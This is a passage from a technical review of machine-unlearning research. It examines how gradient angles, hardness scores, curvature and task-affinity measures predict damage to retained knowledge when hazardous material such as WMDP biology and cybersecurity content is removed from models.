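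Chen and colleagues prove that the cost never falls as $\kappa$ rises, provided the lengths of both gradients stay the same. In the row with $\kappa = 0.5$, doubling the length of the forget gradient without changing its direction doubles the dot product to 1. Yet the best change in retain loss improves from $-0.050$ to about $-0.071$, because the model now needs to move only half as far along $g_f$ to forget the same amount. A developer who ranks viral enhancement and exploit writing by $\kappa$ alone could therefore put them in the wrong order. The full cost formula accounts for the lengths.

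The dot product for a whole model is the sum of the dot products for its layers, so alignment in one layer can cancel opposition in another. Chen and colleagues divide $Q$ among the layers in proportion to the product of each layer's gradient lengths and solve the problem separately for each layer. In their image experiments, this improved both forgetting and retention compared with a single requirement for the whole model.

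### Hardness in an image classifier and a language model

Chen and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, and made five forget sets of varying difficulty. The easiest was one entire class. For the other four, they replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of that class with random images from the rest of the training data, so each forget set was more like the retain set than the one before.

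The estimated hardness followed this mixing ratio closely, with a correlation of 0.994 for the version of HAMU described above and 0.986 for a variant that sets a minimum improvement on the retain set and then forgets as much as possible. Each correlation is based on five points, and the researchers chose the mixing ratios. The correlations therefore show that $\kappa$ tracks similarity between the two sets, but not that it predicts how much forgetting harms performance on the retain set. The same experiment gives some support for this stronger claim, since HAMU and the methods it was compared with all achieved smaller improvements as the mixing ratio rose. When three quarters of the images were drawn at random, only HAMU made noticeable progress on one objective without harming the other, and when all of them were, HAMU failed to do so as well.

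A fully random forget set is an odd target, however, because a model retrained without those examples should do about as well on them as on any unseen examples (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025, *Ascent Fails to Forget*). By the paper's bound, there is a less than 0.03% chance that the retrained model's accuracy on 5,000 such images differs by three percentage points or more from its expected accuracy on new ones. Raising the original model's loss on those images takes it further from the retrained one. A developer removing virology faces neither extreme, because the retain set contains material closely related to the forget set, but the forget set is still a distinct subject.

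The language-model test used Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on a version of TOFU, with 400 question-and-answer pairs to forget. The retain set had 3,600 other pairs in the dissimilar setting, and in the similar setting it also included paraphrases of all 400 forget pairs. Average hardness was $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$ in the dissimilar setting and $6.1 \times 10^{-4}$ in the similar one.

The values are in the expected order, but the difference is small for such a drastic change. This may be partly because $g_r$ averages over the whole retain set, and the paraphrases made up only a tenth of it. If the other pairs still averaged $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$, the paraphrases must have averaged about $25 \times 10^{-4}$, roughly six times as much. The same averaging could hide a risk to virology knowledge from a vaccine developer. If 1% of the retain set were virology with a dot product of 0.9 and the rest had a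 dot product of zero, the average would be only 0.009. Computing $\kappa$ separately for adjacent knowledge would reveal the risk.

The numbers are also hard to interpret on their own, because a dot product near zero can come from short gradients or from nearly perpendicular ones. Chen and colleagues clip gradient lengths to at most 1. If the lengths were close to 1, the formula's costs for the two settings would differ by only about 0.01% at the paper's usual $Q$ and $R$.

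In another experiment on the language model, Chen and colleagues compared HAMU with other methods, including GRU, over three passes through the data. Like Xiao and colleagues' method, GRU removes the conflicting part of the forgetting step, but it does not add a training step on the retain set. Before unlearning, the model predicted 92.4% of retain tokens and 90.7% of forget tokens correctly.

| Method | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy |
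|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the retain set only | −0.22 | −0.10 | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| Gradient difference | +1.45 | +11.28 | 76.9% | 48.5% |
| PCGrad | +1.44 | +11.33 | 76.9% | 48.5% |
| GRU | +105.2 | +105.3 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| HAMU | −0.15 | +2.08 | 97.6% | 75.4% |

HAMU is the only method in the table that improved both losses, but it produced far less forgetting than gradient difference. The methods were not compared at the same level of forgetting, so some of HAMU's advantage in retention may come from stopping earlier. HAMU also reduced retain loss by less than training on the retain set alone did, a hidden harm to retention like the one in the worked example.

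PCGrad made almost no difference here, whereas it preserved most of the MMLU score in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. If the two gradients were nearly perpendicular, projection would have had little to remove. The methods also differ. Xiao and colleagues project within each module, so gradients in one part of the network cannot mask conflict in another, and they leave the retain gradient unchanged. Chen and colleagues project both gradients and average them. It is unclear which of these differences matters, or whether the data explain the gap.

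### From one step to a whole run

Hardness changes during unlearning. Chen and colleagues tracked the image classifier for 25 passes through the data, using the half-random forget set, and $\kappa$ rose as the classifier forgot. They suggest that fewer and fewer directions remain that help with both objectives. The retain loss improved more slowly and then began to worsen, and the stopping rule took effect at about that point or slightly later.

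A value above $\kappa_2$ means that the model, from its current weights, cannot forget at the requested speed without harming the retain set. It does not prove that the developer cannot remove the knowledge without damage, partly because $\kappa_2$ depends on the developer's own choice of $Q$ and $R$. In the worked example, a hardness of 0.9 makes it impossible to raise the forget loss by 0.05 in one step without harming the retain set. A rise of 0.04 is possible, and the retain loss would even fall by about 0.004. If the gradients stayed the same, reaching a total rise of 0.4 would take ten steps instead of eight. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, make the general geometric point that as long as the two gradients differ in direction, some weight changes raise the forget loss without raising the retain loss.

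The gradients also describe only the immediate surroundings of the current weights. For example, a model could have a single weight $w$, a retain loss of $(w^2 - 1)^2$ and a forget loss of $w + 2$. At $w = -0.95$ both losses rise as $w$ increases, so every small step that raises the forget loss also raises the retain loss, whatever the values of $Q$ and $R$. Yet at $w = 1$ the retain loss is zero, slightly lower than at the start, and the forget loss has risen from 1.05 to 3. To get there, $w$ must pass through 0, where the retain loss peaks at 1. HAMU's stopping rule would end the run before the first step, but a developer willing to damage the model temporarily and then repair it could succeed. Nobody knows how often such routes exist in large language models, but the per-step test cannot rule them out.

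Early measurements can also underestimate the harm from unlearning. Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget part of TOFU, and tracked the dot product between the gradient of the unlearning objective and the gradient of the loss on other data. The dot product was about zero near the start, so a developer measuring only then would have expected little harm. It later reached values on the order of $-10^5$, with the worst damage between steps 20 and 40 of about 60. It then returned toward zero because little was left to damage, so a value near zero late in a run does not mean the model has recovered.

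Small errors can also accumulate. Chen and colleagues estimate that, at their learning rate and with curvature typical of image classifiers, the straight-line approximation is off by less than 1% per step. Still, GRU, which uses the current batch to estimate and remove the harmful part of each step, damaged the language model almost as severely as plain gradient ascent did. Those runs used AdamW, which rescales each update, so the model did not take exactly the steps that GRU computed. The number of steps matters too. In the image experiments, HAMU with batches of 512 raised the forget loss by 2.65 and lowered the retain loss by 0.25. With batches of 128, which meant more updates in the same number of passes, it raised the forget loss by 14.7 and the retain loss by 0.42.

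A failed run also does not prove that separation was impossible. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a classifier with two weights and trained it to forget half of one cluster of points. Retraining on the remaining 12 points would have misclassified one of them. Gradient ascent on the forgotten points combined with descent on the others misclassified two, because the forgotten half of the cluster cancelled out the retained half. Further training on the retained points could not repair this, because the classifier had moved away from the better solution and settled into a different local minimum.

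Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove that if a model fits every training example exactly, the loss gradients on the forget and retain sets are both zero. A step based on those gradients only adds whatever random noise the method includes, and the hardness would be zero however entangled the two bodies of knowledge were. Large language models rarely fit their pretraining text so closely, but small models fine-tuned many times on a benchmark like TOFU can come closer to an exact fit.

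Even a complete run shows only how much the loss rises, and models with similar losses can behave differently. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, used several methods to make a handwritten-digit classifier forget one digit. Four methods produced classifiers with nearly the same loss on the forgotten digit, between 4.37 and 4.40, and none of these classifiers recognized it. But on the other digits, the typical gap between the classifier's raw output scores and those of a retrained model was 0.009 with SimNPO and 0.440 with a gradient-projection method.

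A criterion for infeasibility would have to consider every set of weights the developer might reach. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) defines such a quantity, called retain conflict, for each token in the forget set. It is the lowest loss on the retain data that any setting of the weights could achieve while suppressing that token as far as the unlearning objective allows. Words specific to the hazardous subject should have low retain conflict, while ordinary grammatical words should have high retain conflict because the model needs them everywhere. Computing retain conflict directly takes a full optimization of the model for every token, so the paper substitutes a single joint optimization, which identifies the same tokens if those with low and high conflict are clearly separated. Even this requires the computation of an unlearning run, which a developer measuring gradients hoped to avoid.

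## What gradient measurements show in trained models

Published measurements of the angle between forget and retain gradients range from nearly parallel to well past perpendicular. They come from image classifiers, an image generator and language models, and the researchers set up the measurement in different ways, so it is harder than it seems to tell from the angles which models are more entangled.

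### Angles in three kinds of model

*Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) measured the angle in image classifiers before and after grokking. A network that groks fits its training data but does poorly on new data until, after much more training, its performance on new data improves sharply. The "before" version was the one ordinary early stopping would have picked, and the "after" version had usually trained for about 500,000 steps. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, and the forget set was 15% to 50% of the images in two of its ten classes. The cosine fell from 0.999 to 0.426 in a ResNet, a common design for image recognition, and from 0.990 to 0.521 in a smaller convolutional network.

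Gradient ascent did less damage to the ResNet after grokking, as expected from its lower cosine. When Liang and Li used gradient ascent to forget 15% of the images, accuracy on those images fell by 29 points after grokking and 11 points before, while test accuracy fell by only 0.3 points after grokking and 4 points before. In the smaller network, gradient ascent cut test accuracy from 65% to 17%, even though the cosine after grokking was only a little higher than the ResNet's. But the smaller network also forgot far more, so this does not compare the damage at a fixed amount of forgetting.

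Results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, are harder to reconcile with the cosine as a predictor. For this dataset, Liang and Li added a third network, built from piecewise linear functions, and again used gradient ascent to make the networks forget 15% of the chosen images.

| Network | Cosine before unlearning | Accuracy on forget images afterwards | Accuracy on retained images afterwards |
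|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 0.999 | 11.8% | 29.3% |
| Piecewise linear | 0.815 | 15.9% | 14.6% |
| After grokking | 0.426 | 6.4% | 48.5% |

The piecewise linear network had a lower cosine than the network before grokking, but it forgot less and lost more. (The paper gives the same two ResNet cosines for SVHN as for CIFAR-10, to three decimal places, so one pair may be mislabelled.)

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) took a diffusion transformer with 675 million weights, a network that generates images from random noise, and made it draw Labradors when asked for golden retrievers. The cosine started at about 0.8 and fell during unlearning. Their method, UNO, encourages this fall by adding the squared cosine to the loss as a penalty, but the cosine also fell under a projection method without that penalty. With UNO, most of the change came in the first three steps.

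The starting value of 0.8 is not a clean measure of how much the two breeds share, because the "retain" loss in this experiment included training the model to draw Labradors in response to the golden retriever label, so both gradients involved that label. A lower cosine also doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone. In a separate test on photographs of faces, Mandal and Gottwald used UNO to stop a smaller model generating male faces, then briefly retrained it on 20 of them. In this single run, male faces returned 1.36 times as strongly as in a model that had never seen any.

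Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared RMU with their own method, KUDA, as each removed WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge from language models. RMU pushes activations toward a random vector, while KUDA pushes them away from their original direction. To make any conflict easier to see, the researchers replaced Wikitext with benign text close in subject to the forget set. They tracked the angle between the forget and retain gradients for 600 steps. Training minimizes both losses here, so an angle above 90° means they conflict. RMU's angles were mostly between 90° and 120° (cosines from 0 to −0.5), while KUDA's stayed around 90°. Both models averaged about 29% accuracy on WMDP, but the KUDA model scored 54.5% on MMLU and the RMU model 51.9%.

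With Wikitext as the retain set, the paper's main WMDP model scored about 57% on MMLU after either method. The lower scores with biology and security texts could mean that adjacent text creates more conflict, or that these texts do less to protect the general knowledge that MMLU tests.

A developer could not have measured these angles before unlearning. KUDA's retain loss, like RMU's, measures how far the activations have moved from those of the original model. That distance is zero at the start, so the retain gradient has no direction until forgetting steps have moved the activations. A step on the retain loss then pulls them back toward their original values. An angle above 90° therefore partly reflects the retain loss undoing the forget loss's most recent changes.

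### Whether removing conflict helps

If conflicting gradients cause the damage, removing the conflict should reduce it. Xiao and colleagues tested this on WMDP with their one-sided version of PCGrad and with a new method, SAGO (sign-align gradient optimization). For each weight, SAGO uses the forget gradient if the forget and retain gradients have the same sign, and the retain gradient if they don't.

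Suppose the forget gradient is $(3, -2)$ and the retain gradient is $(1, 1)$, with both losses again to be minimized. Their dot product is 1, so PCGrad changes nothing and uses the sum, $(4, -1)$. The signs differ on the second weight, so SAGO uses $(3, 1)$. With learning rate $\eta$, the retain loss falls by about $3\eta$ under PCGrad and $4\eta$ under SAGO, while the forget loss falls by about $14\eta$ under PCGrad and $7\eta$ under SAGO. SAGO protects the retain set better here but makes half as much progress on forgetting.

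The table gives WMDP accuracy followed by MMLU accuracy, in percent. The original model scored 64.4 on WMDP biology, 44.4 on cybersecurity and 59.8 on MMLU. Every run also trained on a retain set.

| Forget loss | Subject | Unmodified | PCGrad | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Biology | 24.7 / 25.1 | 24.5 / 53.0 | 26.0 / 54.1 |
| Gradient ascent | Cybersecurity | 24.7 / 55.6 | 27.0 / 58.5 | 26.2 / 59.7 |
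| NPO | Biology | 30.5 / 38.2 | 32.9 / 55.4 | 30.0 / 56.0 |
| NPO | Cybersecurity | 31.8 / 46.8 | 30.8 / 57.5 | 29.6 / 58.5 |
| SimNPO | Biology | 26.1 / 26.7 | 28.7 / 56.4 | 28.2 / 57.4 |
| SimNPO | Cybersecurity | 31.4 / 51.4 | 31.1 / 57.9 | 29.1 / 58.3 |

PCGrad also helps in settings other than SimNPO on biology, and SAGO adds about another point of MMLU accuracy. Adjacent knowledge recovers much less. Xiao and colleagues also used the RWKU benchmark, training a model to forget well-known people and then testing it on closely related facts. The original model scored 85.1 on those facts. After SimNPO it scored 44.9, rising to 53.5 with PCGrad and 56.9 with SAGO, so even the best run lost a third of the original score.

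These gains are good evidence that changing the gradients helps, but weaker evidence that conflict between them was the problem. Even if two gradients were unrelated, their signs would differ on about half the weights, and SAGO would drop the forget gradient there. Some of the benefit could therefore come from gentler forgetting. Dropping the forget gradient on an equal number of randomly chosen weights would test this.

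Projection can also appear to work while the forgotten material comes back. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies retained examples that closely resemble the forget set. In one setup, a classifier that has learned 20 broad categories of image must forget one type within a category. The other types in that category are the adjacent examples, and images in the other 19 categories are the remote ones.

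The method has two stages. The first raises the forget loss while holding the loss on remote examples at its original value. It leaves out the adjacent examples because their gradients would conflict with forgetting. The second stage repairs the damage to the adjacent examples by training on them, using only the part of the gradient that leaves the average forget loss and the remote loss unchanged.

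With ordinary projection, the average forget loss stayed steady during the repair, but accuracy on the forget set rose. Training on the adjacent examples lowered the loss on the forget examples most like them, while losses on the other forget examples increased and kept the average the same. For instance, four forget examples might each have a loss of 4 after the first stage. If the losses became 0.1, 0.1, 7.9 and 7.9, the average would still be 4, but the classifier would again get two of the four right.

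Cheng and colleagues therefore penalize changes in the whole distribution of losses. They sort the forget losses from before and after, pair them in order and average the squared differences. In the example, each difference is 3.9, so the penalty is about 15 even though the average is unchanged. They report better forgetting and retained accuracy than earlier methods. Any gradient score based on averages can also miss changes that cancel out. A developer could hold the average loss on papers about viral enhancement constant while the model relearned the half closest to vaccine research.

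### Why a cosine near zero can mislead

In a model with many weights, unrelated gradients are almost always close to perpendicular. Two random vectors with $d$ entries typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.0001 for 100 million weights. Real gradients concentrate in far fewer directions, so larger cosines arise by chance, but the gradients for two subjects with nothing in common should still be about 90° apart.

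Unfortunately, it is also what small batches produce for two subjects with a lot in common. Suppose every text has a gradient of length 1, and any two texts, from either set, have a cosine of $c$. The average gradients of two separate batches of $n$ texts then have an expected dot product of $c$ and a squared length of $c + (1-c)/n$, so their cosine is about

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/n} = \frac{nc}{1 + (n-1)\,c}$$

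With $c = 0.01$, batches of 4 texts give a cosine of about 0.04, an angle of 88°. Batches of 100 give 0.50 and batches of 10,000 give 0.99. The forget and retain texts are equally similar in all three cases. Fang and colleagues trained with batches of 4, whereas Mandal and Gottwald computed each gradient over a full validation set to avoid batch noise. This difference could explain some of the gap between an angle near 90° and a cosine of 0.8, although the models and losses also differ. However, batch noise alone would not push RMU's angles consistently above 90°.

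A small cosine between the forget and retain gradients can still matter, because the cosine doesn't depend on their lengths. If the retain gradient is ten times as long as the forget gradient and the cosine is 0.05 (an angle of 87°), gradient ascent on the forget loss raises the retain loss half as fast as the forget loss.

The optimizer also changes the angle. For example, a forget gradient of $(0.1, 1)$ is exactly perpendicular to a retain gradient of $(10, -1)$, so plain gradient ascent on the forget loss would leave the retain loss unchanged for a small step. But AdamW rescales each entry, so its first step increases both weights by about $\eta$, which raises the retain loss by about $9\eta$.

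The angle also depends on which weights are included. Fang and colleagues update one matrix in each of a few chosen layers, so their angle describes only a small part of the network. Format may also affect the gradients. A gradient on WMDP's biology papers partly reflects citations, abbreviations and section headings, so comparing it with a gradient on Wikitext's encyclopedia articles may make the subjects look more separate than they are. If both sets were research papers, the shared format could make the subjects look more entangled.

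Conflict can also hide within a single layer, where agreement in some directions cancels opposition in others. Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, look for it one direction at a time. The weights of a layer form a matrix, so its gradient is a matrix as well. They add the forget and retain gradients and split the sum into separate directions using the singular value decomposition, which also assigns each direction a strength. For a direction $v_i$, they define the alignment of the forget gradient $G_f$ and the retain gradient $G_r$ as

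$$a(v_i) = \frac{(G_f v_i) \cdot (G_r v_i)}{\|G_f v_i\|\,\|G_r v_i\|}$$

Suppose a layer's forget gradient is a two-by-two matrix with 1 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its retain gradient has 1 and −0.9 on the diagonal. The gradients agree in the first direction and oppose each other in the second, so their overall cosine is only 0.05, which wrongly suggests that the two objectives barely interact. The combined gradient has a strength of 2 in the first direction but only 0.1 in the second, where the two nearly cancel.

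Bai and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. If the forget or retain gradient is substantial in some direction but their sum is small there, the two must oppose each other in that direction. Their method drops the weakest directions from each update, so it doesn't have to compute the two gradients separately. The benefit is modest. When an image classifier had to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the average gap between its scores and those of a retrained model was 1.10 points, compared with 1.21 for the best earlier method. On TOFU the average gain was 0.0125. Hidden conflict may therefore be real but cause only a small part of the damage, or weak directions may not reliably show where the conflict is.

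### Damage from curvature

The most serious problem with gradient angles is that the retain gradient of a well-trained model may be close to zero, even without the exact fit that Block and colleagues considered. Training lowers the loss until small changes to the weights no longer help much on average. Near such a point, the slope of the retain loss is a poor guide to how much that loss will rise if the weights move away. The increase depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes.

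For a weight change $\Delta w$, the retain loss changes by approximately

$$g_r \cdot \Delta w + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta w^{\top} H_r\, \Delta w$$

where $H_r$, the Hessian, is the matrix of the retain loss's second derivatives. Suppose a model has two weights and sits exactly at the minimum of its retain loss, so that $g_r = 0$. The curvature is 100 along one weight and 1 along the other. A step of 0.1 along the first weight raises the retain loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$. The same step along the second raises it by 0.005.

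The gradient cosine is undefined at the minimum and unhelpful close to it. If the model is slightly off the minimum, with a retain gradient of $(0.01, 0.01)$, a forget gradient along either weight has a cosine of 0.71 with the retain gradient. To first order, a step of 0.1 along either weight raises the retain loss by 0.001. The actual rise is 0.501 along the first weight and 0.006 along the second. Chen and colleagues' hardness score has the same limitation because it uses the same two gradients.

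Near the end of training, the cosine can also take an extreme value for reasons unrelated to entanglement. Suppose the forget set is 1% of the training data and the retain set is the other 99%. If training has converged, the two gradients, weighted by these shares, must add up to zero. The retain gradient is then 1/99 as long as the forget gradient and points in the opposite direction, so the cosine is −1 whether the retain set is about vaccines or medieval history. Real training rarely converges so completely, and penalties on large weights keep the sum from reaching zero, but a cosine measured on a model's own training data may still partly reflect how far training has gone.

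Measuring the angle again would catch some of this, but only after unlearning has begun. In the two-weight example, a first step of 0.01 along the steep weight gives the retain loss a slope of 1 along that weight. This may explain why Wang and colleagues found a dot product near zero at the start of a run that soon did severe damage.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, improve on using the average retain gradient by using the gradients of individual retain examples. Before each forgetting step, their method computes the gradients of a small batch of retain examples and removes the part of the step that lies in the space spanned by those gradients. They define entanglement as the length of this part. They prove that, to first order, a small step leaves the retain loss unchanged exactly when it is at right angles to all the retain gradients, with angles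 measured to account for the optimizer's rescaling.

Individual gradients can show curvature that is not visible in their average. Suppose half the retain texts have a slope of 10 along some weight and the other half have a slope of −10. The average slope is zero. But if the model's predicted probabilities match the data, the curvature along a weight equals the average squared slope, by a standard result in statistics, so here it is 100. The method would remove this direction from the forgetting step because the individual slopes are not zero.

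The protection is incomplete because a batch of 8 retain texts spans at most 8 directions, out of hundreds of millions in a large model. A larger batch can only increase the measured entanglement, so two entanglement scores are comparable only if they use the same number of texts. For larger steps, Zhou and colleagues rely on an assumed upper limit on curvature. In the two-weight example that limit would be 100, which allows the loss on retain texts to rise by up to 0.5 for a step of 0.1 along either weight. In their tests on memorized text, adding the projection to SimNPO improved a measure of forgetting by up to 62%, and the same measure of retention by 31%. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions it lowered accuracy by only 0.36%, without lowering the MMLU score.

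Fang and colleagues avoid the small-step assumption within a layer by looking at the layer's inputs. Each matrix they update multiplies an input vector, so a weight change at right angles to every input the retain texts produce leaves the output for those texts exactly the same, however large the step. In practice, these inputs have at least a small component in most directions, so the method permits changes in directions where that component is small. Allowing fewer directions protects more knowledge but eventually prevents forgetting.

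Whether this projection helps or harms can depend on the loss it is added to. With adjacent benign text as the retain set, adding it to KUDA's losses raised MMLU from 52.5% to 55.5% (54.5% in another table of the paper). Adding it to RMU's losses lowered MMLU from 51.9% to 51.2%. On a test of forgetting the Harry Potter books, the score for retained knowledge rose from 56.0 to 63.1 with KUDA's losses and fell from 58.4 to 53.6 with RMU's.

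Some direct evidence suggests that flatter models tolerate unlearning better. Liang and Li trained a classifier with an optimizer designed to find regions of low curvature. After gradient ascent on SVHN, its accuracy on retained and test images was 41% to 47%, compared with 25% to 29% for the ordinary classifier and about 48% for the grokked one. But when they alternated ascent with training on the retain set, the flatter classifier's accuracy was 23% to 29%, lower than the ordinary one's 31% to 34%.

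A developer can estimate curvature in one direction by multiplying the Hessian by a vector, without computing the whole Hessian. UNO already does this, and each product takes only a small multiple of the compute needed to run the model once. On the image generator, a UNO step took 1.8 seconds and a projection step took 0.7. Multiplying $H_r$ by the planned forgetting step would give the missing term in the formula above, at least for the start of a forgetting run.

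### Controls for a credible measurement

The simplest control for noise is to split each set at random and measure the cosine between the gradients of its two halves. Suppose this cosine is only 0.2 for both the forget set and the retain set. A cosine of 0.15 between forget and retain batches of the same size is then high. If the noise in the batches is independent, dividing 0.15 by the geometric mean of the two split-half cosines gives a noise-corrected estimate of $0.15/0.2 = 0.75$. Repeating the split many times would show how uncertain this estimate is.

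A random forget set tests whether the score depends on the subject being forgotten. Liang and Li ran unlearning on images drawn from all ten classes but reported no cosine for that case. To explain why the cosine drops after grokking, they suppose that a grokked network consists of many modules and that each image uses about half of them. This would make the gradients of any two images less similar, regardless of which images the model has to forget. If the cosine also fell to about 0.4 for a random forget set, the drop would be a property of the whole network and would not show that grokking had separated the forget classes from the rest.

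For viral enhancement, the developer should compare papers on the topic with other research papers. One retain set could hold papers on vaccine design and another papers on soil chemistry, with the sets matched for length, date and share of technical notation. If the cosine with the soil papers is as high as the cosine with the vaccine papers, the cosine mostly reflects shared format. The developer should use the same loss, layers and batch size throughout, and record the lengths of the gradients and the optimizer's rescaling along with the cosine.

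None of these controls shows that the score predicts damage. Testing that requires measuring the score for many pairs of subjects before unlearning, unlearning the target subject in each pair to the same level of forgetting, and comparing the scores with the loss in performance on retained knowledge. The score should also beat predictors that use no gradients, since comparing the texts takes less compute. The grokking study comes closest to such a test, but it used only three networks on SVHN, and the cosine ranked two of them in the wrong order.

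## Task affinity between subjects

A developer can measure how a training step on one subject affects another by taking the step and checking the result. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty, Amid and colleagues, 2021) built a score this way for computer vision, where one network often has to perform several tasks and some tasks are learned better together than others. Nine tasks can form 511 groups, so training a network on each group to find the good ones would take a lot of computation.

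### The lookahead score

Fifty and colleagues record the loss on task $j$, take one trial training step on task $i$, and record the loss on $j$ again before discarding the step. The affinity of $i$ onto $j$ is the relative fall in the loss:

$$Z_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(w - \eta\, g_i)}{L_j(w)}$$

The score is positive if the step on $i$ helped with $j$ and negative if it did harm. It is averaged over a whole training run. In the paper's networks, each task has its own output layers, and the trial step changes only the layers that all tasks share. A language model has no separate layers for virology, so the step would change all its weights.

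Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00 on virology papers and 3.00 on papers about enhancing viruses. A training step on the enhancement papers lowers the virology loss to 1.98, so the affinity of enhancement onto virology is $1 - 1.98/2.00 = 0.01$. From the same starting weights, a step on the virology papers lowers the enhancement loss to 2.85, so the affinity of virology onto enhancement is $1 - 2.85/3.00 = 0.05$.

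Task affinity can differ between the two directions, whereas a gradient cosine is the same for both. The affinity of enhancement onto virology is relevant to how much virology the model would lose in unlearning, because unlearning changes the model using the hazardous texts. The affinity of virology onto enhancement is relevant to how later training on ordinary virology would affect the hazardous knowledge. If it is high, a customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model on vaccine papers might accidentally restore some of that knowledge.

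### What the score adds to a dot product

For a small step on $i$, the loss on $j$ falls by about $\eta\,(g_i \cdot g_j)$. Dividing by the original loss gives

$$Z_{i \to j} \approx \frac{\eta\,(g_i \cdot g_j)}{L_j(w)}$$

With plain gradient steps, this formula is asymmetric only because it divides the same dot product by different losses. That asymmetry may have little to do with knowledge. If a model has a loss of 1.0 on exploit code and 2.5 on written security advice, the affinity of the advice onto the code will be 2.5 times the affinity of the code onto the advice, perhaps only because code is more predictable than prose. A developer who wants to estimate retain cost should therefore record the absolute change in loss as well as the ratio.

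In the virology example, the absolute changes also differ, at 0.02 and 0.15. With plain gradient steps this means that the steps were too large for the formula. Curvature also affects the result, and its effect grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose the dot product alone would lower both losses by 0.16, but curvature adds back 0.14 to the virology loss and 0.01 to the enhancement loss. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the dot-product term shrinks tenfold and the curvature term a hundredfold, so the two losses would fall by 0.0146 and 0.0159. Nearly all the asymmetry has gone. Repeating the measurement at several learning rates would show a developer how much of an asymmetry depends on step size. (AdamW can make an asymmetry persist at any step size if it rescales each subject's gradient separately.)

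Curvature matters even more when the developer reverses the step to unlearn. In gradient ascent, the dot-product term changes sign but the curvature term does not, so both now raise the loss. A reversed enhancement step would raise the virology loss by $0.16 + 0.14 = 0.30$, fifteen times the 0.02 by which the ordinary step lowered it. An affinity of 0.01 would have made the two subjects look almost independent. For unlearning, the trial step should therefore go in the direction the developer plans to take.

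Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, use the small-step formula with its sign reversed, and describe it as a single-step guide to which data unlearning will harm and in what order. They trained a model on facts about invented authors from TOFU, then applied gradient ascent to one of two forget sets. The first contained only facts the model had learned. The second added an equal number of unseen facts about the same authors. The gradient on the unseen facts had a much larger dot product with the retain gradient, and the measured damage was larger with the second set. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answer on the learned forget facts was about 0.3 in both runs. On retained authors, it had fallen from 0.995 to 0.66 with the first set and to 0.41 with the second.

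This is encouraging because forgetting was almost equal in the two runs. But the comparison covers only two forget sets, and Kim and colleagues recomputed the dot products at every step, so a developer measuring only at the start might not have seen the difference. The result also suggests a risk for virology, because research papers on pathogens contain many findings that a model never learned, and trying to make it forget them could add damage without removing any knowledge.

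### Cheaper and broader variants

The lookahead score needs extra passes through the network for every task. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026) avoids most of these passes by computing the small-step formula from gradients that training already produces, with an adjustment for optimizers that carry over part of the previous update. On the paper's four datasets, this took 9% to 71% less time than the lookahead score.

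The complete method, called ETAP, then corrects the affinity scores against real results. It trains networks on a few groups of tasks, often five or ten, and measures how much each task gains compared with training alone. It uses these results to fit a curve that converts affinity scores into predicted gains, and a second model that adjusts the prediction according to which tasks are in the group.

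Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, use "affinity" differently, to mean how well a model performs on a task after training on a given group of tasks. Finding this for every pair among 100 tasks would take nearly 5,000 training runs. Their method, Grad-TAE, instead trains one model on all the tasks and computes the gradient of its output for each example. It assumes the outputs change linearly with the weights during fine-tuning, so predicting the result for any group becomes a logistic regression with the gradients as inputs. A random projection first compresses each gradient from hundreds of thousands of numbers to a few hundred. The linear assumption held fairly well in their tests, with a squared error of at most 3.5% when fine-tuning moved the weights by up to 10% of their norm.

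On a social-network dataset with 100 tasks, Grad-TAE estimated the results of full training for larger groups with a relative squared error of 2.7%, using about 3% of the computation. That corresponds to a typical error of about 16%. Grad-TAE also estimates performance rather than gain. If every pair of tasks scored between 0.70 and 0.80, guessing 0.75 each time would give an error below 0.5% by this measure without distinguishing helpful partners from harmful ones.

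Similar scores already help set the mix of training data for language models. *DoGE* (2023) describes a method that takes the dot product of each subject area's gradient with the summed gradients of all areas, and gives more weight to areas that help the others or that the model has not yet learned well. A developer could compute the same dot products for virology and pathogen enhancement. However, *DoGE* uses them to decide how much text from each area to train on, not to predict the effect of removing an area.

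### How well affinity predicts gains from joint training

Fifty and colleagues used their score to group five vision tasks on Taskonomy, a large collection of indoor scenes. Networks trained on these groups had a total test loss 10% lower than one network trained on all five tasks. Grouping tasks by the cosine similarity of their gradients gave equivalent results there but took more computation.

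Their evidence for using affinity to choose a single partner is weaker. For nine facial attributes, they compared the accuracy each attribute reached with its highest-affinity partner and with its true best partner, and reported a correlation of 0.93. One attribute gained far more from its best partner than any other did, and excluding that attribute from the published figures lowers the correlation to about 0.63. The highest-affinity partner was the true best partner for two of the nine attributes and the worst partner for one.

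*"It's a Match!"* (Azorin, Gallo and colleagues, 2023) tested six scores more directly. The researchers trained networks on each of the five Taskonomy tasks alone and on every pair, then compared each score with the actual gains from training tasks together. The table gives the Pearson correlation across all pairs, the average rank correlation for each task's possible partners, and the number of tasks for which the score picked the best partner.

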